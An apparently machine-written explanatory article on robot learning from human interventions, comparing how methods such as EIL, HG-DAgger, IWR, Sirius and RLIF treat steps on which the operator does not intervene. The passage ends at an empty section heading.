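# Treating the absence of operator intervention as approval in robot learning

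## How people supervise learning robots and what gets recorded

Many robots learn while a person, called the operator, watches. The operator lets the robot act, takes control when something goes wrong, and gives control back once the problem is resolved. Software records the session and uses the record to train the robot further. The operator does nothing for most of a typical session, so most recorded steps have no explicit feedback. Some learning methods treat those steps as evidence that the robot acted acceptably, and treat a takeover as the limit of what the operator will tolerate. Other methods treat inaction as weaker evidence of approval, or as no evidence. This difference matters because a robot that learns from its own uncorrected behavior may keep repeating whatever its operators let pass.

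### Policies, rewards and values

The example here is a robot arm that loads a dishwasher. The state is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at a given moment, including the joint angles, the plate in the gripper, and the positions of the racks. The robot observes the state only through camera images and sensor readings, which engineers often loosely call the "state" as well. An action is the next motor command, such as a small downward movement of the gripper. The policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

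The simplest way to get a policy is to copy a person, which roboticists call behavior cloning. Someone steers the arm through the task repeatedly, and the training software adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded action in each recorded situation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors compound under this method. If the gripper drifts slightly off the plate, it reaches a situation that no demonstration covers, and the policy may have no good action to take there. DAgger, an influential algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot run and then asking an expert for the right action in every state the robot reached. Ten minutes of dishwasher loading could require thousands of answers. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) objects that such labeling is mentally demanding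 and can be unsafe, and that many of the questions are redundant. It is less work for a person to watch the robot and step in only when necessary.

In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as 1 if a plate is standing securely in the rack and 0 otherwise. Someone has to define that reward. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Rewarding the car for a short trip is easy, but there is no obvious equation for safe driving, and aggressive and defensive drivers would want different equations. Because rewards often come late, many methods also learn a value function, written Q(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s. Q is usually the reward expected from then on, so higher values are better.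 In some methods that learn from interventions, including that of Spencer and colleagues, Q is a cost, so lower values are better.

### A session at the dishwasher

Suppose the arm already has a first policy, cloned from demonstrations, and works for ten minutes at ten steps a second. The operator stands beside it with a second, smaller arm for steering the first. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, a guide to the company's open-source robotics library LeRobot, describes a routine that closely fits this case.

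About two minutes in, the arm lowers a plate toward a slot that already holds a glass. The operator sees that they will collide and pauses the policy, so the arm holds its position. The operator then takes control and backs the plate out to a position well covered by the policy's training, which the guide calls recovery. For the correction, the operator sets the plate into a free slot. The operator then hands control back, and the policy continues from the arm's current position. Nobody resets the scene, and this sequence can repeat several times before the dishwasher is full.

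Operators step in for different reasons. The LeRobot guide advises them to intervene when the robot is about to make an irreversible mistake, hesitates, or strays from the expected path. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the situations that call for a person in HIL-SERL, a widely used system that combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers. The arm may get stuck and oscillate around one spot with smaller and smaller movements, or a wrong Q estimate may drive it steadily away from the object. The operator may also take over because an obstacle is in the way during normal exploration, even though nothing is wrong with the learning. The timing of interventions also provides information about the task. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to intervene when the robot has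 trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a narrow slot, and to return control once it is through.

### What the log holds

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe a compact log format. Their system, Sirius, stores four items for each step: the state, the action, the task reward, and a flag for where the action came from (a human demonstration, the robot, or a human intervention). They write the behavior of the human and robot together as

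$$\pi(a \mid s) = I(s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + (1 - I(s))\,\pi_R(a \mid s)$$

Here π_H is the operator's way of acting, π_R is the robot's policy, and I(s) is 1 when the operator intervenes and 0 when not. Only one of the two terms is ever active. For the dishwasher, with separate columns for the two sources of action, a few lines of the log might look like this:

| Step | State | Robot's action | Human action | Takeover flag |
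|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240 | Plate above a slot with a glass in it | Lower the plate | None | 0 |
| 1,241 | Plate closer to the glass | Lower the plate | None | 0 |
| 1,242 | Plate almost touching the glass | Overridden | Raise the plate | 1 |
| 1,441 | Plate standing in a free slot | Overridden | Open the gripper | 1 |
| 1,442 | Gripper empty above the rack | Move to the next plate | None | 0 |

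No column records whether the operator was watching contentedly, watching with growing doubt, or checking a phone, so rows with a flag of 0 look the same in each case. The LeRobot script also records no frames during a pause. If an operator stops the arm, looks more closely and lets it continue without a correction, the frames apparently would not show the hesitation.

Suppose the dishwasher operator takes over three times in a ten-minute run recorded at ten steps a second, for 200 steps (20 seconds) each time. The operator then controls 600 of the 6,000 steps, and the other 5,400, or 90% of the record, are silent. Consecutive silent steps form a silent stretch. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) defines the intervention rate as the steps the expert controlled divided by all steps, which is 10% here. For the expert's effort, it instead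 counts every step when a person has to monitor the entire run, so the dishwasher operator's effort includes the nine minutes spent watching without steering.

How a learning method labels those 5,400 steps therefore decides most of what the arm learns. The proportion is not exact, because a method can give some steps more weight than others. Sirius does this with a weighted form of behavior cloning, which maximizes the average of

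$$w(c)\,\log \pi_R(a \mid s), \qquad w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where c is the class of the step, P(c) the share of that class in the log and P\*(c) the share that the designers want it to have. Liu and colleagues raise interventions to half of the total. They set the last steps before each takeover to zero, on the view that the robot was already going wrong. Their operator took about 2 seconds to react, or 15 steps of their robot, so they drop 15 steps each time.

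At the dishwasher's faster rate, 2 seconds are 20 steps, or 60 steps for three takeovers. Leaving aside the original demonstrations, each of the 600 takeover steps gets a weight of 0.5/0.10 = 5, and each of the remaining 5,340 silent steps gets 0.5/0.89, or about 0.56. A takeover step therefore counts nearly nine times as much as a silent one. Even so, half of what the policy imitates is its own earlier behavior, which is included because nobody objected to it.

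A recording option can also determine whether steps without operator intervention are available for learning. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* says that, by default, this kind of session records only the human corrections, each as a separate episode. The user must turn on another option to keep the robot's own steps. With the default, the dishwasher session would be saved as three short episodes, without the 5,400 silent steps. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, the instructions for another robot-learning package, also describes an "expert-only save mode" for online training.

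### Who decides when control changes hands

In all of these cases, the operator chooses when to take over. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) calls this human-gated control and contrasts it with robot-gated control, in which a learned component determines when to bring the person in. One robot-gated method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when the current state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, and keeps within a budget for human interventions. *Physical AI* (2026) describes another, KnowNo, which requests help when more than one plan remains plausible.

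A lack of human input might indicate approval only under human-gated control, where a person could have stepped in at any time and did not. Under robot-gated control, it shows that the robot's own estimate of trouble stayed low, and the operator may have been in another room.

Human-gated control requires someone to monitor the robot constantly, which Liu and colleagues list among the limitations of Sirius. They chose it anyway to make sure that the robot's tasks succeeded during real use. Spencer and colleagues add that people cope badly with sporadic demands for real-time input, and that such demands can make the robot's motion unstable. Some recent work tries to keep the safety while removing most of the labor. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, and a human can still take over as a backstop. When the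 operator doesn't intervene in such a system, the behavior they leave alone is produced jointly by the policy and the agent that corrects it.

Interventions also differ in how much they teach the learner. A takeover shows that the robot was going wrong and demonstrates a better action, while a stop signal shows only that it was going wrong. In LeRobot, the space bar pauses the robot and the tab key starts a correction. If the dishwasher operator had only had a stop button, the log would hold three points at which the arm should not have continued, but no examples of what to do instead. The learner would then have to find good examples elsewhere, and the steps without intervention would be the easiest source. Spencer and colleagues caution that even in a takeover, the operator's correction can't be assumed to be optimal with robot arms, which are harder to steer than cars.

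### Supervision by exception and by consent

Engineers considered machines that act unless someone objects long before robots learned from the objections. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers share control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and introduced a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level five, supervision by consent, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, supervision by exception, it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it.

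When the person does nothing, a machine supervised by consent waits, while one supervised by exception proceeds. If the dishwasher arm had to ask before placing each of forty dishes, the log would contain forty explicit answers. Because the arm is supervised by exception, the log contains three objections and no approvals. Supervision by exception is a rule about whether the machine may go ahead. Treating silence as approval adds a claim about what the operator thought, and that claim needs some other basis.

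The dishwasher example also fits supervision by exception only loosely. On the 1978 scale, the machine tells the human about an action early enough to stop it. The arm announces nothing, and each of its steps lasts a tenth of a second, so an operator with a 2-second reaction time will see about twenty more steps before responding to a movement they dislike. The operator therefore can't veto an individual step, such as step 1,240, but can only object to the direction of the movement, and has to choose when. Air traffic controllers who supervise by exception face the same timing problem, because an early intervention is hard to justify and a late one means taking over a situation that may already be deteriorating.

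### Four readings of a silent step

Late in the session, the arm sets a mug down at a tilt, so water will collect in its base, and the operator does nothing.

One can read a step without operator intervention as acceptable. In expert intervention learning, Spencer and colleagues treat a state and action as good enough if the operator does not intervene, even if the operator would have acted differently.

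On one reading, the tilted mug receives no penalty but also earns no credit. This reading follows the approach of methods that *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes as penalizing behavior that leads to intervention.

The strength of non-intervention as evidence of approval can depend on the operator. A fussy operator's silence is stronger evidence that the robot's behavior was acceptable than a lenient operator's. It also matters how reliably the operator intervenes, since real interventions are often delayed, inconsistent or noisy, according to *GAINS* (2026).

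The step can also have no label, as in HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, which learns its actions only from the steps under human control. Without a label, someone has to check the dishwasher afterwards to find out what happened to the mug.

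## The case for counting uninterrupted behavior as good enough

A person teaching a robot to load a dishwasher rarely cares which free slot a plate goes into. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) start from tasks like this, where several solutions are acceptable and the user has no preference among them. They argue that users often just want the robot to perform well enough that nobody has to step in. By that standard, behavior that nobody interrupted was good enough, and discarding it means discarding most of the session.

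Spencer and colleagues' method is expert intervention learning, or EIL. They later published a longer version of the paper with another experiment and an appendix of proofs.

### The good-enough region

EIL rests on a three-part model of what the operator does:

1. The operator regards some set of state and action pairs, written G, as good enough.
2. While the robot stays in G, the operator does not intervene, even if the robot's action differs from the one the operator would have chosen.
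3. As soon as the robot leaves G, the operator takes over and steers it back.

If all three assumptions hold, the operator always intervenes outside G and never inside it, so a step without intervention must be in G. Anyone who doubts this conclusion must doubt the model, especially its assumption that the operator intervenes "as soon as" the robot leaves G.

The model also explains why EIL should need little feedback. Learning a complete value function would require asking the operator about every action in every state. A robot that only has to be good enough can learn just one level set of that function, the boundary where the score crosses a particular value, like a contour line on a map. Steps without intervention lie on the acceptable side of the boundary, and a takeover shows that the robot has just crossed it, so the operator never has to give a score or answer a question.

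### From a session to constraints

In EIL, the robot always picks the action with the lowest cost Q(s, a). Q only has to sort actions correctly around a threshold B, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. Each part of a session puts a different constraint on it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{on silent steps before the pre-takeover window}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{in the pre-takeover window}\\
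Q(s,a) &< Q(s,a') \ \text{ for every other action } a' && \text{during a takeover}
\end{aligned}
$$

Counting broken constraints gives a function that is hard to minimize. Spencer and colleagues therefore replace each count with a hinge loss, which is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{good}} &= \max(0,\; Q(s,a) - B)\\
\ell_{\text{bad}} &= \max(0,\; B - Q(s,a))\\
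\ell_{\text{takeover}} &= \sum_{a'} \max(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a small robot car drives for 60 steps before the operator takes over and steers for another 20. EIL labels the first 45 robot steps good and the last 15 bad. If the operator had not intervened, it would have labeled all 60 good. If Q currently gives step 20 a cost of 0.3, that step adds 0.3 to the loss, and training pushes its cost down. If Q gives step 50 a cost of −0.2, that step adds 0.2, and training pushes its cost up. A bad step that already has a cost of 0.4 adds nothing. The car in the experiments chooses among 64 preset motions, so each takeover step yields 63 comparisons between the operator's choice and the alternatives, or 1,260 for the whole takeover.

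The 45 good labels are necessary because a Q that put every action in every state above B would satisfy all 15 bad labels and mark no boundary.

The length of the window is a matter of judgment. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps because their car plans 15 steps ahead, about 3 meters, and typically heads toward a bad state for that long before reaching it. Sirius also uses 15 steps, but this is a coincidence, since its number reflects reaction time.

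The relaxed losses allow a trivial solution in which Q equals B for every action in every state. Q − B, B − Q, and every difference in Q between two actions are then zero, so all three losses vanish even though this Q gives a good action the same value as a crash. The original constraints exclude this solution because their inequalities are strict, but the hinge losses allow it. The appendix, which contains the proof of the performance guarantee and a counterexample to a rival method, doesn't rule it out either. The car's Q is a weighted sum of features and B is 0, so setting every weight to zero produces this solution.

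The usual remedy is a margin, such as requiring bad steps to have a cost of at least B + 1 and good steps a cost of at most B − 1, but neither version of the paper mentions one. Training that starts from nonzero weights may have reached a useful solution before the empty one. The trained cars did learn to drive, so the flaw seems to be in the printed formulas rather than the results.

### What the guarantee covers

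In each round of EIL training, the robot drives, and the software adds the newly labeled steps to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy to minimize the loss on the whole collection. But each new policy visits different states, so a good fit to past data does not ensure good behavior on the next run.

Spencer and colleagues adapt a proof from DAgger to deal with this. They show that at least one of the policies produced during training has a low expected loss on the states it visits. That loss is at most the average loss of the best single set of parameters, chosen in hindsight over all rounds, plus the regret. The regret is how much worse the successive policies did on average than that best set. With a suitable training rule, it shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate.

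The same proof covers learning from the good and bad labels alone, so in principle a robot whose operator has only a stop button can use EIL.

However, the guarantee concerns the loss, which only measures agreement with the labels. If the operator lets a bad habit pass, a policy that keeps the habit has a low loss. The constant Q also has zero loss, so it satisfies the guarantee trivially. In addition, the fast rate at which regret shrinks holds for strongly convex losses, roughly those that curve upward everywhere, but hinge losses are made of straight pieces. A standard penalty on large weights would add the curvature, but with B = 0 and no margin, it would also make the all-zero weights the single best solution.

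### Copying recoveries without avoiding them

Spencer and colleagues object that a policy that learns only from takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, can copy every recovery perfectly and still keep getting into situations it has to recover from.

Their counterexample has two forks. Going left at the first fork leads to bad states, where the operator always takes over and demonstrates a left turn at the second fork. Going right avoids the bad states. The table gives the penalties for the four possible policies, with one point for each bad state or wrongly copied action.

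| First fork | Second fork | Penalty for leaving the good-enough region | Penalty for not copying the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

Unlike EIL, which uses both columns, HG-DAgger uses only the last, so its training does not favor a policy that goes right at the first fork over one that requires a takeover on every run.

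This is a sound reason to consider when takeovers happen, but it gives less support to treating silence as approval. Penalizing the left turn that led to the takeover would separate the policies just as well, without crediting the uninterrupted runs. One full demonstration that goes right at the first fork would also separate them, and human-gated methods usually start from demonstrations. In the car experiments, every method received a demonstration.

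### What happened on the car

The test vehicle, a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner, had to follow a rough path down a hallway and around a sharp right turn. Its Q combined a few features of each planned motion: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and how far it stayed from obstacles and from the path. In simulation, with a programmed operator, EIL had lower error than behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on both segments for the same number of samples.

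On the real car, a human operator tried to intervene as consistently as possible, using collisions and jerky steering as the criteria. The sample counts below are what each method needed before the car reliably took the right turn without a collision. The last two columns describe the policy after 24 training runs.

| Method | Operator samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
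|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

EIL's policy was 38% less jerky than HG-DAgger's and came within 18% of the human driver. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger's car weaved because its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches that the operator had left alone.

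On everything else in the table, EIL lost to HG-DAgger. It needed 39% more operator samples and twice as many samples in total before it stopped colliding, and its final policy drove about 4 centimeters closer to obstacles. This reverses the simulation result on sample efficiency, though the paper presents the real-car results as confirming it. In the 2020 version, Spencer and colleagues concluded that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. The longer version describes the same numbers as a clear performance boost from implicit feedback, which fits them less well than the 2020 conclusion.

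Jerkiness alone is also a weak measure. Behavior cloning drove more smoothly than anything else in the table, including the human, but never learned to avoid collisions. The comparison covers only one corner, with no repeated training runs reported.

### Lenient, inconsistent and late operators

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues programmed an operator to take over whenever the cost it assigned to the robot's action exceeded a limit, and they tried five limits from −1 to 1. After 200 steps, an intermediate limit gave the best results. A very strict operator takes over so often that the robot makes few mistakes to learn from, and training resembles behavior cloning. With a very lenient operator, the robot gets neither corrections nor demonstrations and fails to learn. EIL makes leniency more harmful because it labels every tolerated mistake as a good step.

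Another experiment used an inconsistent operator. The task was a simple racing game played from raw pixels, and the operator was a neural network trained on it by reinforcement learning. The network often gave very different scores to frames that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good ones bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then plateaued. Since HG-DAgger doesn't treat the absence of intervention as approval, inconsistent takeovers evidently do damage in other ways too. Spencer and colleagues take the result as an indication of what might happen with a novice operator. They had announced a user study of less consistent operators in their 2020 paper, but the longer version has this simulated one instead.

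The assumption that operators intervene at once has since been tested under harder conditions. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) collected takeovers from people supervising a car in a two-dimensional driving simulator. They asked the operators to become more lenient as the policy improved, so some of the delay was deliberate. Operators also took over late without being prompted, for instance when they waited to see whether the car would recover.

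On a busy four-lane highway, EIL's car crashed or left the road in every run and covered about 130 units of distance, against 510 for HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an overly optimistic cost function, which counts many steps as good even though the car was already going wrong when the takeover comes late. Spencer and colleagues had expected a badly chosen window to degrade EIL gradually toward HG-DAgger's level, but here EIL fell far below it. This happened even though Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps and in the end counted a step as good only if it lay outside the longer one.

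EIL did worse than HG-DAgger in some tests but better at a roundabout. There, 30% of its runs ended in a crash or similar failure, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger, and the two completed the task equally often. At an intersection, their failure rates were nearly the same, and EIL completed the task slightly less often.

Zhu and colleagues propose still using silence as evidence, but adjusting for how lenient the operator was. Operators rate each takeover on a four-point scale, from an early response to a minor mistake up to a takeover that came too late. The method then compares pairs of segments, such as one interrupted by an operator with a tolerance of 3 and one left alone by an operator with a tolerance of 2. The accumulated cost must have exceeded 3 in the first and was at most 2 in the second, so the interrupted segment was worse. If the silent operator was the more lenient one, the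 segments can't be ranked this way and the method draws no conclusion. With these comparisons, the highway car covered 928 units and failed in 34% of runs.

### Imitating the robot's own silent steps

EIL requires only that an uninterrupted action fall on the acceptable side of the boundary, so the robot can still choose a different action. Weighted imitation is stricter because it trains the policy to reproduce the uninterrupted actions themselves.

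*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* introduced an early version, intervention weighted regression (IWR), partly because EIL compares the operator's action with every alternative. That comparison works for 64 preset motions but not for an arm that can move by any amount in any direction.

IWR's argument for keeping steps without intervention also differs from EIL's. A policy trained only on takeovers may change a lot between rounds and start failing in new places, where no corrections exist. Training on the robot's own steps as well keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the arm keeps reaching the difficult spots for which it has corrections. This argument requires only that the old behavior be good enough to get the arm to those spots, not that the operator approved of it.

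The procedure is simple. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers and half from everything else.

The tests used a simulated arm that remote operators watched in a web browser and steered by moving a smartphone. They started from 30 demonstrations and ran for three rounds of supervised practice. On a task that required threading a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded in 87% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 75%. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR averaged 88% and HG-DAgger 70%.

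The silent steps seem to account for some of this gain. A version of IWR that pooled all the data without rebalancing reached only 75% on threading, no better than HG-DAgger, but the two methods had also collected different data. A further test therefore trained all three methods on the same final datasets. On the data collected with HG-DAgger, success rose from 75% with takeovers and demonstrations only to 80% with silent steps added, and to 87% with rebalancing. On IWR's own data, the figures were 81%, 86% and 87%. Silent steps seem to help by about five points on both datasets, while the benefit of rebalancing varies. Results differed by several points between training runs, so these are rough estimates.

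Sirius, the system by Liu and colleagues, keeps IWR's even split but sorts the remaining data more finely:

| Class of step | Share of training weight |
|---|---|
| Takeovers | 50% |
| Pre-takeover window | 0% |
| Original demonstrations | Same as their share of the data |
| Other robot steps | The remainder |

If demonstrations make up 20% of the data, uninterrupted robot steps get 30% of the weight. IWR puts demonstrations and uninterrupted robot steps in one class, so the demonstrations lose influence as the amount of robot data grows.

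Liu and colleagues justify copying the steps in which the operator did not intervene by observing that the robot usually behaves reasonably on its own. This is more plausible in their setting than it would be elsewhere, because the operator rescued every failing run, so each of those steps belonged to a run that ended in success.

Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool, and by 27% on two real-robot tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method, with 32 trials each, and one operator supervised each task.

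Two further experiments tested whether steps without intervention are useful for training, and they support different conclusions. In the first, Liu and colleagues varied the share of training weight given to human takeovers. Success peaked when that share was 50% and fell as it rose toward 100%, where the robot's own steps would have no weight. They suggest that the training data became too uniform. This is good evidence that steps without intervention contribute something.

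In the other experiment, they limited the memory to 500 runs and compared rules for what to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions worked best. It matched or beat keeping everything, with only 15% of the runs on the nut task and 30% on the tool task, and training converged twice as fast. Deleting the most-interrupted runs, on the theory that uninterrupted runs are the cleanest examples, did worse. If the absence of intervention marked the most valuable behavior, this second rule should have done better than the first. It probably didn't because a run without any intervention mostly repeats what the robot can already do.

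### Later systems and a less favorable test

More recent methods often keep Sirius's weighting but count fewer of the uninterrupted steps as good enough. *DexHiL* (2026) applies the weighting to a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements) that controls a robot hand. In runs with interventions, it keeps only the part from the last takeover to the completion of the task, so uninterrupted stretches between takeovers no longer count.

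*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) gives zero weight to robot steps from failed runs, even if the operator did not intervene, and varying weights to those from successful runs.

Sirius has also become a baseline for newer systems. *ARMADA* (2025), which adds automatic failure detection, cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA had more room to improve because the way it rewinds the robot led to more interventions at the start. *MILE* (2025) raises the more basic objection that neither EIL nor weighted imitation models why the operator chose not to intervene.

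Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) report the least favorable evidence in *Old Experience, New Lessons*. They took a recent method that learns only from corrections and added the robot's own actions, as IWR or Sirius does. When each method collected its own data, both additions lowered the success rate on all five simulated tasks. On a three-piece assembly task, it fell from 94% to 65% with IWR and 62% with Sirius. When all methods trained on one shared dataset, both additions lowered the success rate on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the policies reinforced mediocre actions that had never triggered an intervention.

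Some of the conflict with the earlier results probably comes from the setup. The corrections-only method already succeeded more than 90% of the time on four of the five tasks, so training on the robot's own actions had little room to improve performance and much more room to reduce it. The simulated teacher also let the robot act for longer between checks as training went on, to mimic a person who intervenes less as the robot improves. Some of the steps without intervention were therefore unmonitored, and EIL's model of the operator gives no reason to count those as good. Repeatedly training the robot to copy itself may have reduced performance over the 250 rounds of data collection, compared with three in the IWR and Sirius studies, but it can't explain the losses on the shared dataset.

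Results on a real tomato-picking robot were more mixed. Learning from corrections alone succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. Sirius and a method that copies robot actions only from successful runs each succeeded in a few more. IWR, which copies all robot actions, did worst and failed every trial in which the upper tomato was at the back of the plant. On this task, copying uninterrupted actions helped only when the method was selective about which ones it copied.

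Li and colleagues' own method reached 80%. It runs later versions of the policy, trained on more corrections, on situations recorded when the operator did not intervene. Where those versions agree on an action, the robot trains toward a range of actions around it. The original action only sets the width of that range, so the robot learns from periods without intervention without having to copy what it did in them.

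## The case for learning from the takeover alone

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that for many tasks it is easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who notices a mistake but corrects it badly, by slamming on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation. The argument also applies to robot arms, which are hard to steer well.

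On this view, the useful information is the operator's decision to intervene. The robot doesn't have to copy the operator's correction, as it does in HG-DAgger, or its own uninterrupted steps, as it does in Sirius.

### From takeovers to rewards

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, works in rounds:

1. The training data start with a few demonstrations, which may be flawed. Every step in them has a reward of 0.
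2. The robot runs its policy while the operator watches. The operator can take over, steer for a few steps and hand control back, several times in one run.
3. The software gives a reward of −1 to the last step before each takeover and 0 to every other step, including the operator's own.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on all the steps collected so far, and the next round begins.

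The algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not choose, such as the operator's. Luo and colleagues used an existing off-policy algorithm without changing it.

Only one step per takeover has a penalty, but the value function spreads it backward. Here Q is expected reward, so higher is better, and training pushes it toward

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

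where γ, the discount, is 0.99. Suppose a certain course of action always leads to one takeover and no others. The last robot step has a value of −1 and the step before it −0.99. Ten steps earlier the value is −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, and a hundred steps earlier it is about −0.37.

RLIF therefore needs no fixed pre-takeover window. Suppose the dishwasher arm reaches the same point above the rack in many runs. Half the time it goes left, toward the glass, and the operator takes over ten steps later. The other half it goes right and nobody intervenes. The shared point has a value of about −0.45, while going left has a value of −0.90 and going right has a value of 0. Training makes the policy go right more often, and the value of the shared point rises toward 0. The same mechanism solves the two-fork problem that Spencer and colleagues raised against HG-DAgger, because going left at the first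 fork leads to a penalty on every run.

RLIF also doesn't treat the operator's steering as a model to copy. A clumsy recovery by the operator is not penalized unless it leads to another takeover, and the robot is free to find a better one. However, 0 is the highest possible reward, so a run without a takeover gets a perfect score whatever the robot did. RLIF therefore implicitly treats the absence of a takeover as approval, even though it doesn't separately label steps without one.

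### Whether a silent step earns zero or one

That position is more explicit in the paper's theory, which gives a reward of 1 to every step without an intervention and 0 to the others. Luo and colleagues explain that this keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and differs from the algorithm's rewards only by a constant, so the result is the same.

For a run that never ends, they are right. Adding 1 to every reward adds 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), to the total. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. But if a run ends after T steps, the addition is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on how long the run lasted:

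| Run without a takeover | Total with 0 and −1 | Total with 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The arm places the plate, and the run ends after 50 steps | 0 | 39.5 |
| The arm hovers over the rack for 200 steps | 0 | 86.6 |

The theory's rewards favor hovering over finishing the task, while the algorithm's rewards can favor ending the run early. If continuing the task carries a 20% chance of a takeover, continuing is worth up to 0.2 less than ending the run at once. The arm would then do better to drop the plate if that ended the run before the operator could react.

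Researchers know this effect well from other kinds of imitation learning. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes two tasks in which the robot can end the run early or keep going. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward long or short runs does well on one and badly on the other. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the bias in a method that learns its rewards from demonstrations. With positive rewards, the agent never learned the task and every run lasted until the time limit. With negative rewards, runs were shorter, but when a run could end in more than one way, the agent succeeded less often than with neutral rewards.

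*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes the problem occurring with stop signals that end the run. When the researchers trained the policy as if nothing could follow a stop, its success rate collapsed. It learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, because a stop cut off all later rewards. Their remedy is to keep counting the estimated value, V(s′), of the state in which the operator stopped the robot, which changes the training target for a stopped step from −1 to −1 + γV(s′). If the software treats every ending this way, as a pause in an endless run, the two reward schemes are equivalent again.

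### What the timing has to convey

RLIF makes no assumption that the operator steers well, but it does assume that the operator intervenes at informative moments. Luo and colleagues model this with

$$
P(\text{takeover} \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
\beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_H) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_R) + \delta\\
1 - \beta & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here a_H is the action the operator would take, and a_R is the robot's action. Q_ref is the operator's standard of judgment, which can be much better than their steering. The gap δ is the tolerance threshold, and β is typically 0.95.

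Taken literally, the model implies that the operator interrupts even a faultless robot on one step in twenty. This does little harm, because the false alarms fall equally on all good actions. The model is less realistic about silence, because it treats each step as an independent chance to notice a fault, whereas a person who looks away misses many consecutive steps. Under the model, a fault lasting three steps goes unnoticed with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so for faults that last more than a moment, the model is nearly equivalent to EIL's assumption of an immediate takeover.

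Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy that maximizes the intervention reward can fall short of the best possible one:

$$
V^* - V_{\text{RLIF}} \;\le\; \min\left(V^* - V_{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V_H\right) + \frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}
$$

V is the expected total of the true task reward. V\* is this total for the best policy, V_H for the operator's own policy, and V_ref for the reference policy, which is the one behind the operator's judgment. The first term is how far the better of the operator's policy and the reference policy falls short of the best policy. In the second term, ε is the larger of the share of steps on which the learned policy's action differs from the operator's and the share on which it differs from the reference policy's. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.5. This is a small loss, since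 rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest possible total is therefore 100.

The loss may be larger for a real arm, which can move in any direction by any amount. Two policies will then almost never choose exactly the same action, so ε is close to 1 and the second term becomes 10.

The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the operator's policy in the first term, so it is never lower than RLIF's. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but they compare only worst cases, which doesn't settle which method does better on a given task. The proof also assumes the operator applies the same tolerance threshold in every state. Pronovost and colleagues prove that with weaker interventions, many policies can avoid takeovers without doing the task.

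### Informative and random timing

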